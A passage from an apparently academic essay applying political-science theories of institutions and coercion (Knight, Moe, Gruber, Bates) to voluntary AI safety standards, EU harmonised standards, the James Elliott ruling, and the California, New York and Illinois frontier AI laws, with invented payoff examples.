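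To illustrate with the numbers from the Nash bargain, suppose a shared testing programme would produce a gain of 1 but would also teach the weaker company enough to cut the stronger one's breakdown value in their next negotiation from 3 to 0. The stronger company's share of that negotiation would fall from 4.5 to 3. Even if it took the programme's whole gain of 1, it would be 0.5 worse off, so it would refuse. The weaker company would gain 1.5 and would be willing to compensate the stronger one, but it may not have the money now, and the stronger company has no reason to trust a promise to pay later. Busch and Muthoo find that such refusals are more likely when bargaining power is very unequal.

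Functionalists can include all of this in their models, since everyone involved is still rational and wants to gain. But when A and B solve the shared problem equally well, that problem explains only why they choose one at all, and the first developer's better alternative explains why they choose A. A functionalist who accepts this has a better theory, but can no longer hold that institutions take their form from the problems their creators share. Knight's chapter describes its difference from the standard theories as one of emphasis. That seems fair when explaining why institutions exist, but it seems to understate the difference in explaining their content.

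### Evidence from a standards committee

If Knight is right about a particular standard, the committee's records should show that all sides wanted some standard but ranked the drafts differently. A company that fought a clause, lost, and then supported the final text would be a good example. If the company would have preferred no standard, Moe's theory is more likely to apply.

Delay should be greatest over the clauses that divide costs or advantages. In Fearon's model, the expected delay grows as the possible deals become more unequal. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year in total, each side loses 1 a year without it, and both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. If the two possible deals split the benefit 60–40 one way or the other, and the sides do not settle at once, the expected delay is about nine months. If the deals split it 90–10, the expected delay is more than three and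 a half years.

Delay should also favour the side that loses less from it. In another version of the model, neither side knows how much the other loses while they argue. The winner gets 1 a year, the loser gets nothing, and each side's yearly loss without a deal is between 1 and 2. A side that loses 1.2 a year will hold out for up to 11 years, while one that loses 1.8 gives up after about 14 months. These figures are not forecasts for a real committee. There, ISO's deadline for finishing a project also strengthens any company that would be content with no standard.

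Slow work alone is weak evidence of bargaining over shares, because experts' disagreement about a difficult measurement can also cause delay. Quick agreement is ambiguous too. Fearon points out that parties have little reason to bargain hard over a deal nobody can enforce, so a committee might approve a demanding safety standard quickly because its members do not expect to follow it.

The terms themselves are better evidence. Ensminger and Knight check whether the people with more resources are also the ones who benefit from the rule. If the members settled on an obvious or familiar solution regardless of whom it favoured, coordination would explain the rule better. Competition also matters, because a company that others can easily replace has to accept less favourable terms. In a standards committee, one would compare each company's preferred text with the final text and ask how well that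 company could have managed without a standard.

The company with the best alternatives often has the best engineers too, so it might get its way because it was right rather than because of its bargaining power. Changes over time can help to separate the two explanations. If a company's own format loses customers while its engineers stay, Knight would expect the next revision of the standard to be less favourable to it, whereas if expertise explained the outcome, we would expect no change. Clauses on which a company's technical advice goes against its commercial interest also help to separate them, but outsiders may struggle to find these clauses because ISO's voting rules encourage everyone to put objections in technical terms.

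## Moe and Gruber: institutions imposed on those who lose

A company bargaining over a standard can refuse if the terms are bad enough, but Terry Moe is interested in people who have no such choice. A law applies to everyone in the country, and those who dislike it must obey or emigrate. Moe's 1990 article "Political Institutions: The Neglected Side of the Story" called political institutions "weapons of coercion and redistribution", as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a page of graduate students' notes. He returned to the argument in 2005.

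Moe applies the argument mainly to government agencies in democracies. He deliberately chose the hard case, because an agency that an elected legislature creates by constitutional means looks much more like cooperation than a conqueror's institutions do, and those obviously rest on power.

### The argument in premises

Moe does not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under democratic rules, any coalition with enough votes can use public authority, which is the legal right to decide on everyone's behalf.
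2. To get those votes, legislators and interest groups with different aims must agree on a design for the new institution. Each joins only if it expects to gain.
3. The coalition must also offer terms that officials will accept, since nobody has to work for the agency.
4. Once the agreement becomes law, it binds everyone, and the police and courts enforce it.
5. The losers cannot leave, unless they leave the country.
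6. The winners therefore do not need the losers' consent and have little reason to pay for it.
7. The institution can thus benefit everyone who agreed to create it and still leave others worse off than before.

Suppose five groups of equal size vote on a new agency that would give 2 to each of three groups and take 4 from each of the other two. It passes three votes to two. The winners gain 6 in total and the losers lose 8, so society as a whole loses 2. In a market, the two losers would decline to take part, and there would be no deal.

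The three winning groups are insiders, meaning those who agree to create an institution. The other two are outsiders, who must live with it without having agreed. Moe argues that the difference hardly matters in a business firm, where owners, managers and workers agree on their own conduct, but that it does matter in a government agency, because its insiders agree on everybody's conduct.

Moe accepts much of the functionalist theory in steps 2 and 3, including its use of cooperation as an explanation. Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, for example, argue that a coalition of legislators and interest groups uses an agency's procedures and reporting duties to keep officials to its purposes. Murray Horn argues that such coalitions protect their agencies from later legislatures because a group will offer a legislator less for a benefit that the next legislature can cancel. Moe objects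 that these theories disregard the people outside the coalition.

Cooperation and power also depend on each other. The three winning groups can impose the agency only if they hold together. The 6 they gain comes out of the losers' 8, so if they could not impose the agency on the losers, they would have nothing to share and no reason to bargain.

Moe concedes that a functionalist who counts only the insiders can correctly call the agency mutually beneficial. This concession matters because it makes part of the dispute about whose gains and losses the theory should cover. Counting only insiders is no more correct than counting outsiders too, but a writer has to say which they are doing.

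Douglass North and Barry Weingast explain how England's Parliament gained power over the Crown in the seventeenth century. Kings could not borrow enough because lenders knew that a sovereign could refuse to repay. A stronger Parliament and independent courts made the promise to repay believable, which helped both the kings and the lenders. But Moe points out that the kings did not see it that way at the time. They resisted fiercely, and it took violence and revolution to settle the matter. Even an insider who eventually gained had to be forced to accept the deal. Ordinary people had no part in it, and the theory gives no reason to assume that they gained from it.

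### The robber and the victim

Moe's simplest example is a robber who demands "your money or your life". An economist could call this a voluntary exchange, because the victim would rather lose the money than die, but most people would call it coercion. Moe thinks the two descriptions refer to different sets of options. Before the robber arrived, the victim could keep both the wallet and the life. The robber has removed that option, and the victim chooses freely between the two that remain. Handing over the wallet is better than dying, but it still leaves the victim worse off than before.

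This is a form of agenda control, the power to decide which options others can choose from. The robber exercises it by removing the status quo as an option. A legislature does the same when it changes the law, because outsiders can then obey the new rules or face punishment but cannot go back to the old ones. Moe is comparing the structure of the two choices, not the morals of robbers and legislators.

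Someone who controls the agenda can also preserve the status quo by keeping options that others would prefer from coming up for decision. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that elites often hold on to their position this way, without having to win an open fight. To extend Moe's example, suppose residents want a lamp in the street where the robber works, but the robber's cousin decides what the town council discusses and never lets the lamp come up. The residents lose nothing they already had, but they don't get the lamp.

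Moe explains the survival of institutions by blocking, whereas functionalists say that an institution survives because none of its members would do better by leaving. A government agency can outlast the coalition that founded it because abolishing it takes a new law. In the United States, either house of Congress or the president can block a bill, so the agency's supporters need to control only one of the three. A different and much weaker coalition can therefore protect an agency that it could never have created. This makes survival poor evidence that the agency still benefits a majority, let alone everyone.

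Moe argues that none of this requires new mathematics. The victim, the taxpayer and the resident of the dark street are rational, and each picks the best option available. The analyst only has to record which options someone removed or excluded, and compare the outcome with those too. In the example of the five groups, each loser is 4 worse off by this comparison, whether or not we call it coercion.

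### Go-it-alone power

In *Ruling the world* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that some states can create an institution without the others, which then join even though they would have preferred that it had never existed. Gruber called this go-it-alone power. States that have it can remove the status quo without breaking the law, as a robber does, or holding public authority, as a legislature does.

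Suppose several large AI developers are thinking of adopting a common standard, which a small developer does not want. These payoffs are invented for illustration:

| | Large developers together | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| **No standard** | 10 | 5 |
| **Standard exists, small developer stays outside** | 12 | 1 |
| **Standard exists, small developer joins** | 13 | 3 |

The small developer does best with no standard, when it gets 5. Once the large developers adopt one, customers begin to ask for it, and a small developer that stays outside gets only 1. Joining costs money because the standard suits larger firms, but it still leaves the small developer with 3. The small developer therefore joins willingly. Someone who looked only at that decision would see a gain of 2, although the developer is 2 worse off than it was before the standard.

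The large developers have this power because of their middle payoff, the 12 they get from a standard without the small developer. They get only 10 with no standard, so they will go ahead whatever the small developer does. They do not have to threaten it or even think about it. If they got only 9 without the small developer, they would need its participation, and it could keep its 5 by refusing. They would then have to offer it at least 5, which would leave them up to 11 of the 16 that the standard produces when everyone joins. Knight describes this kind of bargain, in which everyone gains but some gain more.

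Whether a group has go-it-alone power is therefore a factual question about whether its members would benefit from the institution if nobody else joined. In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2004) expects the most influence to go to participants who are least unhappy without an institution, or who can remove the status quo. Being content without an institution is much the same as having a high breakdown value, which is Knight's source of power. Removing the status quo lowers everyone else's breakdown value.

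Gruber's main cases are the European Monetary System (EMS), which limited movements between European currencies, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999), Gruber argues that Italy and the United Kingdom joined the EMS only to avoid being left behind, because France and Germany could have created a system without them. The Italians and the British would have preferred the earlier arrangement, in which exchange rates floated, but it was no longer available with France and Germany going ahead.

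NAFTA is a more doubtful case. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber presents Mexico as a developing country that joined for the same defensive reason. On this reading, the United States and Canada changed the status quo, and Mexico would have preferred no agreement at all. But the political scientists Lusztig and James report that Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, initiated the three-way accord. In *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, Cameron likewise describes Mexico as seeking economic benefits and Canada as the reluctant party.

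Gruber's reading could still be right. The United States and Canada already had a trade agreement, and Salinas may have asked for a wider one because that agreement had made Mexico's old position worse. Knowing who proposed NAFTA is therefore not enough. We would also need to know whether Mexico's government would have preferred a world with neither agreement, and Moe acknowledges that such comparisons are difficult. Treating Mexico as a single player is also a problem, because a government can be an insider while many of its citizens are outsiders. Lusztig and James recount that in the spring of 1990 Salinas was exploring free trade while publicly denying that he wanted a deal with the United States, for fear of a backlash at home.

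### Why winners build awkward agencies

Moe argued that winners usually do not build agencies that work well, though we might expect them to if they can impose what they like. He made the argument in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", a chapter in *Can the Government Govern?*, edited by Chubb and Peterson (1989). Wikisum's notes on the chapter quote him as writing that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

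One reason is that today's winners may lose the next election, and their opponents would then control the agency. So the winners protect the agency in advance. They can write detailed duties and procedures into the law, staff the agency with professionals who resist interference, keep political appointees to a minimum, restrict oversight by politicians, and send disputes to the courts. These protections also make the agency slower and harder for the winners themselves to direct.

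An invented example shows when the protection is worth the loss of usefulness. Suppose an unprotected agency is worth 10 to its supporters in each term of office, but nothing once their opponents take over. A protected agency is worth only 8 a term but survives a change of government. Let *p* be the probability that the supporters lose the next election. Over two terms, the unprotected agency is worth 10 + 10(1 − *p*) on average and the protected one 16, so the supporters do better with protection whenever *p* is above 0.4. At even odds, the protected agency is worth 16 and the unprotected one 15, so the supporters would choose an agency they know to be a fifth less useful.

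The other reason is compromise. Opponents who lack the votes to stop a bill may still have enough to bargain over it, and they use them to weaken the agency's design. They ask for procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay. They also want politicians to be able to influence the agency, and the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. A president then adds another layer of structure, because presidents want an administration they can control from the centre.

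The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work, illustrates both reasons. According to Wikisum, Moe argued that unions, fearing what later governments would do, obtained the clumsy provisions that force the agency to act, and that business obtained the agency's fragmented organisation through compromise. Moe gave similar accounts of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency.

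A law on testing AI models could go the same way. Its supporters might write particular tests into the statute to stop a later government from dropping them, even though the tests would soon be out of date. Its opponents might accept the law on condition that the agency prove a danger in court before acting. The agency could end up running obsolete tests and unable to act on the results. A functionalist would probably see a poor solution to a shared problem, whereas Moe would ask who had wanted each clause.

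That question has to be answered from the records of the negotiations. If a strong agency is taken as proof that the winners were powerful, and a weak one as proof that their opponents were, the theory fits any agency and so can't predict what form one will take. Moe's cases avoid this problem to the extent that they show a particular group asking for a particular provision.

de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, raises a different difficulty: Moe treats uncertainty about elections as a constant, although some parties have much more to fear than others. Japan's Liberal Democrats, for instance, held power without a break from 1955 to 1992. In de Figueiredo's model, when one side is likely to keep winning, only the weaker side protects its programmes. The numbers above give the same result. A party with a 10 per cent chance of losing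 does better with an unprotected agency (19 against 16), while one with a 90 per cent chance of losing does better with a protected one (16 against 11). An agency wrapped in safeguards may therefore be the work of a group that was briefly strong and expected to be weak again.

De Figueiredo also finds that two sides can sometimes agree to leave each other's programmes alone. In the example, each side would then have an unprotected agency worth 10 in both terms, for a total of 20 rather than 16. Uncertain elections make this truce easier to keep, because both sides expect to lose often enough to need the other's restraint. A side that nearly always wins has little need of it. This finding restores repeated cooperation to a subject that Moe had explained largely by fear.

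Protection by statute works best where laws are hard to change. De Figueiredo, drawing on Moe's later work with Michael Caldwell, reports that in a parliamentary system the next majority can usually repeal the laws the last one passed.

### Compensation, consent and baselines

Followers of Coase would object that winners and losers can bargain. If an institution increases the total benefit, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If it reduces the total, the losers can pay the winners to drop it. So they should not end up with an institution that does more harm than good overall.

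Moe answers that such deals are rare because they are hard to arrange. Someone has to identify the losers, agree on amounts and make the promise hold after the next election. This answer is especially strong against functionalists. They say that institutions exist because bargaining is difficult, so they cannot assume it is easy when their argument needs losers to be compensated. Where the winners do not need the losers' support, they also have no reason to pay. In the example of the small developer, the large developers gain 3 and could cover the small developer's loss of 2, but the small developer joins without being paid.

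Groups that pay to stop a harmful institution still end up worse off. In the agency example, the two losing groups stand to lose 8 between them, and the three winners stand to gain 6. The losers could pay the winners 7 to drop the plan, and both sides would prefer this to the agency. But the losers would still be 7 worse off than if nobody had proposed it, and the winners would have gained 7 by threatening to pass a law.

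A defender of democracy might say that the losers accept the system as a whole because they lose some votes, win others, and on balance do better than they would under another constitution or none. Moe replies that people are born into a political system without agreeing to it and mostly cannot leave. This is true, but it shows only that they did not consent. A group that loses 4 on one law and gains 2 on each of three others is 2 ahead, even if it never agreed to the constitution. Moe would have to show that the same groups keep losing, which happens in some countries and not in others.

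Moe's other reply is better. Even if the constitution benefits everyone, that does not explain why a particular agency exists or why it has its particular powers. For example, a safety agency's duty to go to court before it acts cannot be explained by saying that democracy is a good bargain overall.

The hardest objection concerns the baseline, the situation against which we judge whether someone is better or worse off. The robber's victim is better off than dead but worse off than before the robbery, and both comparisons are correct. Moe accepts this and asks only that writers state their baseline. People may still disagree about the word "coercion", which for many of them depends on how large the loss was and whether anyone intended it, but they can agree on the size of the loss.

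That works for the robber because we know the victim would otherwise have walked home with the wallet. With institutions, the alternative is harder to know. The small developer had 5 before the standard. Suppose that, without a standard, accidents would have frightened customers away and cut its earnings to 2. By joining, it gets 3, which is 2 less than it had before but 1 more than it would have had without the standard. Moe usually compares with the original status quo, and Gruber with a world in which the institution never existed. The two baselines give the same answer only if nothing else would have changed.

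We can't tell from either baseline whether the loser had a right to what it lost. If the victim had stolen the wallet from the robber that morning, the options and payoffs would be the same, but we might feel less sorry for the victim. Similarly, the small developer may have earned part of its 5 by skipping tests and leaving strangers to bear the risk. A standard that ends this makes the developer worse off and the strangers safer. Without the standard, it is the strangers who live with a decision they had not made. Moe's method can count their gains as well as the developer's losses, if the analyst includes them.

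Payments are also hard to classify. Moe imagines a rich country that pays a poor one to accept troops on its territory. Both governments prefer the deal to no deal, so neither loses as the robber's victim does. Yet the rich country gets what it wants by changing the poor one's options, and the troops' arrival may narrow other countries' choices. Moe leaves such cases open and recommends starting with force and coercion, where at least one party clearly loses.

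### Coercion that creates value

In *The New Institutionalism* (2014), the political scientist Robert Bates argues that coercion can create wealth as well as take it, which limits what follows from Moe's argument. In the prisoners' dilemma over safety tests, for example, a law that forced both developers to run the test would give each of them a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Bates argues that scholars of institutions have not followed up this insight.

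Bates's main evidence is Kenyan farming in the 1970s. The government compelled farmers to join cooperatives, and most farmers could sell to only one licensed buyer. This surprised Bates, because Kenya's government called itself capitalist. Many farmers still tolerated the controls and opposed proposals for more competition. Because a farmer could not sell the crop to anyone else, the cooperative could safely lend against it. It also fined growers who planted coffee bushes too close together, because crowded bushes are hard to inspect and spread disease to neighbouring farms. A grower who paid a fine was plainly coerced, but may well have earned more over the years than without the rule.

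Uganda's coffee board had almost the same statute as Kenya's, but it took up to 60 per cent of coffee export revenue. Kenya's board took less than 10 per cent and spent much of that on services for the industry. Bates attributes the difference to politics. Kenya's president, Jomo Kenyatta, depended on votes from the coffee-growing regions, while Uganda's rulers came from the dry north and used the board to pay for projects there.

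Bates's findings are compatible with Moe's argument, because Moe says that winners may impose losses, not that they always do. But Bates's comparison shows that we cannot infer that people lost by an institution from the text of its rules, or from evidence that someone imposed it or that people could not leave it. Kenya also gives functionalism little support, since the growers' gains depended on who held power. After Kenyatta's death the presidency passed to Daniel arap Moi, whose supporters in the west grew grain and little coffee. Within months Moi sent auditors and prosecutors into the coffee board and the cooperatives, and moved their funds to bodies that financed the planting and storage of grain.

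## Whether a voluntary standard can coerce

The main objection to applying Moe's theory to standards is that a developer can ignore an ISO standard it dislikes. The losers in Moe's theory must obey the rules or emigrate, and a Kenyan coffee grower who disliked the rules had no other buyer. A company does not face arrest for lacking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Mueller and Yoo count this freedom among the strengths of private standards, and add that companies that dislike a standards body can start another. In the mid-1990s the web pioneer Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers lost patience with the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which went on to standardise the web.

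Critics usually complain that voluntary standards are too weak. Mueller and Yoo concede that a standard against algorithmic bias costs a company money and may bring it no early benefit, so companies may ignore it or adopt it for show. A standard that companies can ignore so easily hardly seems coercive.

However, the robber's victim could refuse too. What matters is whether a company that refuses can carry on as before. Let *s* be what a company gets before the standard exists, *j* what it gets by adopting the standard, and *o* what it gets by staying outside once others have adopted it. Two companies from the earlier examples compare as follows:

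| | Before the standard (*s*) | Adopts it (*j*) | Stays outside (*o*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second developer, which preferred format B but accepts A** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Small developer, when large ones go ahead without it** | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Both companies do 2 better by adopting the standard than by refusing it. But refusing would leave the second developer no worse off than before, while it would take the small developer from 5 to 1. Moe's kind of loss requires *s* > *j* > *o*. If ignoring a standard leaves a company where it was, then *o* equals *s*, and no sensible company will adopt a standard that makes it worse off. The objection is correct in that case, but it fails when something lowers *o* below *s*.

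The objection also applies only to the companies that a standard addresses, because someone harmed by a badly tested model could never decline the test.

### Presumption of conformity

European product laws often state their requirements in general terms and leave the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the law. A producer may prove compliance in some other way, but that is usually more work. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) examines the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which required a provider of a high-risk system that did not use the standards to explain how else it would meet the requirements. The draft also required outside assessors to take part in European standards work or keep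 up with it, so an assessor would know the standard well but would have to learn a company's own method from scratch. The extra work of proving compliance another way may help explain why, according to EUROGIP's *Free access to European harmonised technical standards*, harmonised standards are in practice the main route to the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the legal status of these standards in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott had laid the floors of a Dublin youth centre on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a sulphur mineral. The floors and ceilings cracked, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. Ireland's High Court found that the stone failed the Irish version of a European standard, particularly on sulphur, and that Irish Asphalt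 had broken its contract. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret a European standard, which a private body had written.

The Court answered that it did, because the standard "forms part of EU law". The presumption applies only to products that meet the standard, and it lets them circulate throughout the EU. The Commission had also requested the standard, monitored the drafting and given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Producers could prove compliance by other means, but the Court held that the standard still had legal effects. An optional standard can therefore change the legal position even of companies that do not use it.

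The Court gave the standard less weight in the contract dispute itself. It held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts on how or when to test the stone, because the directive behind it dealt with market access, not proof between buyer and seller. The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (2024) reads the whole judgment narrowly, as a ruling on the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, still describes the standards as non-binding but thinks the judgment could lead to more involvement by European judges.

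On both readings, a producer may refuse to use the standard, but the presumption makes refusal expensive. EU law had already recognised this problem in Directive 98/34, which the Court quoted. The directive covered technical rules that were compulsory "de jure or de facto". Its examples of de facto rules included national laws that gave a presumption of conformity to anyone who met a technical specification.

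If a standard is part of the law, people might expect to read it without paying. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards supporting EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024). In March 2024 the Court of Justice set aside that judgment and annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure (case C-588/21 P). Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark. CEN and CENELEC stress in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the standards remain under copyright. Free access helps a small company find out what a standard requires, but it does not make the requirements cheaper to meet or give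 the company a say in them.

### State laws in the United States

American states refer to standards more loosely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". Neither clause obliges a developer to follow a particular standard or hire an assessor. A developer could presumably comply by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided it was unhelpful. When developers publish reports on new models, they are "encouraged, but not required" under the law to match industry best practices.

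The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical to California's law. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices", and its clause on third parties is the same.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the other two states do not require this. The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

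The effect of Illinois's audit requirement depends on what counts as "generally accepted" in a field this new. An earlier version of California's bill also required annual audits, but only from 2030, because the "nascent industry of AI auditors" needed time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Whoever writes the first widely used method for auditing frontier developers may therefore decide, in effect, part of what Illinois law requires.

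In California and New York, a standard gains force when a developer puts it in its own framework, because the developer must then comply with that framework. The maximum penalty for a breach is $1 million in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But a developer can remove the standard if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Unlike Moe's outsiders, it is therefore subject to obligations that it chose and can revise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls instead for a federal law under which agencies could start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

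Two less conspicuous provisions of SB 53 give outside documents more influence. Under the first, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on reporting safety incidents. A developer that chooses to follow it counts as complying with the state's own reporting rules, but then breaks state law if it breaks the guidance. This is a small American version of the presumption of conformity. The second requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier developer each year, taking into account widely accepted international standards, among other things. An international standards committee could therefore affect which companies the law covers.

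### Buyers, courts and insurers

A government can also give a standard force by refusing to buy from suppliers that do not meet it. The larger the government's share of a supplier's sales, the more the supplier stands to lose. Directive 98/34 counted some voluntary agreements with public authorities as de facto regulation but expressly excluded the specifications in public tenders. That exclusion seems reasonable for a supplier with many other customers, but for one that sells only to public hospitals, the tender has much the same effect as a law.

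Private customers can do the same, and a law on one company may reach others through its contracts with them. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* expects the Act to affect many New York businesses indirectly, through their commercial relations. Companies that sell certificates have an interest in encouraging this demand. HITRUST's *Understanding California's SB 53 Law for AI Governance and Compliance* advertises that certification "reduces compliance risk", although SB 53 gives no legal credit for a certificate.

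Liability can also press companies to follow a voluntary standard, though less visibly. Mueller and Yoo point out that a company whose carelessly built AI injures someone can already owe damages under ordinary American law. To decide what careful developers do, a court may well look at a widely used standard. In the Dublin case, the stone had failed to meet an officially optional standard, which helped the builder prove that it was unfit.

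Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of facing a $10 million claim. Without a standard, it would lose the case six times in ten, so its expected loss is $300,000 a year. With a standard, it would lose five times in ten if it complies and eight times in ten if it does not. Complying costs $100,000 a year.

| | Expected damages | Cost of following | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
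| **No standard exists** | $300,000 | 0 | $300,000 |
| **Follows the standard** | $250,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| **Ignores the standard** | $400,000 | 0 | $400,000 |

The developer follows the standard and ends up $50,000 a year worse off than before the standard existed. An insurer that based its premiums on these risks would produce the same result without a trial. The developer is coerced in the sense of *s* > *j* > *o*, although nobody has ordered it to do anything. People who might be injured could still gain if the standard prevents accidents, a benefit the example leaves out.

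Governments can also threaten to regulate. Mueller and Yoo think this threat leads companies to adopt stricter standards than they otherwise would, and they recommend keeping it credible. A company that adopts a standard to avoid a law it fears more is choosing between options the government has arranged, which is agenda control in Moe's sense.

### Four tests

These routes differ so much that the word "voluntary" does not settle whether someone was coerced. Four questions help more:

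1. **Who is worse off than under the original status quo?** The comparison is with the situation before anyone proposed the rule, and it has to include people who had no seat on the committee.
2. **What does refusal cost?** The relevant figure is *s* − *o*, the fall from the old position to the position outside. It also matters who caused the fall.
3. **Could the losers block the rule?** A party that had a veto and did not use it probably got something in return.
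4. **Were alternatives kept off the agenda?** This question finds people who lost nothing they had but missed something they would have preferred, like the residents who never got their street lamp.

If nobody is worse off and no better alternative was excluded, a functionalist explanation may be enough, and Knight's theory can explain any unequal division of the gains. Moe's theory fits best when the losers could neither easily refuse the rule nor block it.

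### Three hard cases

A free connection protocol such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol seems the least coercive. The likely losers are companies that sold custom connectors or promoted a rival protocol. A company can refuse the protocol without harm at first, because the old connectors still work, but refusing becomes harder if partners stop maintaining them. The losers cannot stop others from adopting the protocol, but they can publish a different one without anyone's permission, so it is hard to keep alternatives off the agenda. Functionalism explains most of this case, and Knight's theory helps to explain why one company's design won.

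Later revisions of the protocol are less clearly voluntary. Suppose a small service adopted the old version and was content with it. If the other companies move to an incompatible new version, the service must pay to rewrite its software or lose its connections, and it may be worse off either way. It could have declined to join at the start with little loss, but it now depends on the protocol, and a committee in which it may have little say decides what changes. Moe's theory may therefore describe what happens after a service joins, even though joining was voluntary.

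A paid management certificate is harder to judge. Suppose getting and keeping one costs $50,000 a year. That is 5 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $1 million, but 0.005 per cent for one that takes in $1 billion. The small company is worse off if its customers would have bought from it without a certificate but now insist on one. But an unknown company may gain the most from a certificate, because a famous one already has a reputation. How much a company loses by refusing to get certified depends on how many customers insist, which researchers could find out from contracts and tenders.

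The small company has little chance of blocking the standard, since more than a quarter of the national bodies' votes would have to go against it. Even if the standard were blocked, customers could ask for a different certificate. The company's alternatives depend mainly on whether buyers accept other evidence, such as test results. If they do, the certificate is mostly a way to reassure strangers. But if every large buyer demands the same certificate, the company is in the position of Gruber's reluctant joiners.

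Whether a standard that gives a presumption of conformity can coerce a company depends mostly on the baseline. Compared with its position before the law, the company may be worse off, but the law caused that, and it seems odd to call the standard coercive for adding an easier way to comply. The standard can also leave a company worse off than it would be under the law alone. Suppose that proving compliance independently costs each of two companies 10, and that a standard based on the larger company's existing procedures cuts that company's cost to 4 and the smaller one's to 8. Both save money, but the larger company gains a cost advantage of 4. If it uses this to lower its prices, the smaller company may lose more in sales than the 2 it saved.

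Some institutions can block such a standard. Ho-Dac notes that national governments and the European Parliament may object if it does not fully meet the law's requirements. Small companies and members of the public have no such right. The Commission also largely controls the agenda. In its request to the standards bodies in the Dublin case, it asked them to name, as a rule, only one test method for each product characteristic. If the committee wanted to add other characteristics, it had to submit them to the Commission separately.

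The party least free to opt out of a voluntary standard may be a government that wants stricter rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union recalled that Germany had broken EU law by imposing extra requirements on construction products that already met harmonised standards. Germany had to admit those products, so Germans who wanted the stricter rule were outsiders in Moe's sense, even though the standards were voluntary for every company. The ban on extra national requirements also has a good functional explanation, because it prevents governments from using safety rules to keep out foreign goods.

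### What a committee's membership can prove

Much of the case against standards bodies rests on who sits on their committees. Furendal, in *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, reports that over half the members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. Furendal sees a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the body meant to regulate it. The risk is real, but a committee might have the same makeup simply because it needed people who understand AI.

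A fact helps us choose between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that capture and a real need for expertise are equally likely, and that either would fill a committee with company engineers nine times in ten. Seeing the engineers then leaves the probability of capture at 50 per cent. Now suppose we learn that the committee weakened a test against the advice of its own specialists. If that happens in six out of ten captured committees and one out of ten others, the probability of capture rises to about 86 per cent.

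Both explanations can also be true of the same committee. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments turn to standards bodies because legislatures struggle to translate their aims into technical requirements, and that this leaves choices about values to industry. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Companies could choose their regulator but could not go without one. The inference problem arises again here because Clark works at Anthropic, so the proposal draws on an insider's knowledge and would also govern that insider's employer.

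If developers with no European sales and no customers asking for a certificate still follow a standard, they probably find it useful. If only developers under pressure follow it, they are more likely trying to avoid the consequences of refusing. University and government testers have no product to sell, so if they see the same data as the companies' engineers and recommend the same threshold, expertise is the more likely explanation for that threshold.

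Successive drafts can show who changed a rule and in which direction. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed told companies not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the text the governor approved reduced developers' obligations after pressure from the technology industry, and that it closely follows California's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' common framework as the basis for a de facto national standard. A functionalist could reply that similar laws save everyone work, but the laws would also have been similar if both states had adopted the stricter rule that New York's legislature first passed.

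## What international standards bodies have done when states and firms disagreed

In the mid-1980s most countries still wrote their own product standards. By 2010 ISO and IEC committees were writing the great majority of new ones. American companies liked this change much less than European companies did, and the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli tried to find out why.

### European and American firms at ISO

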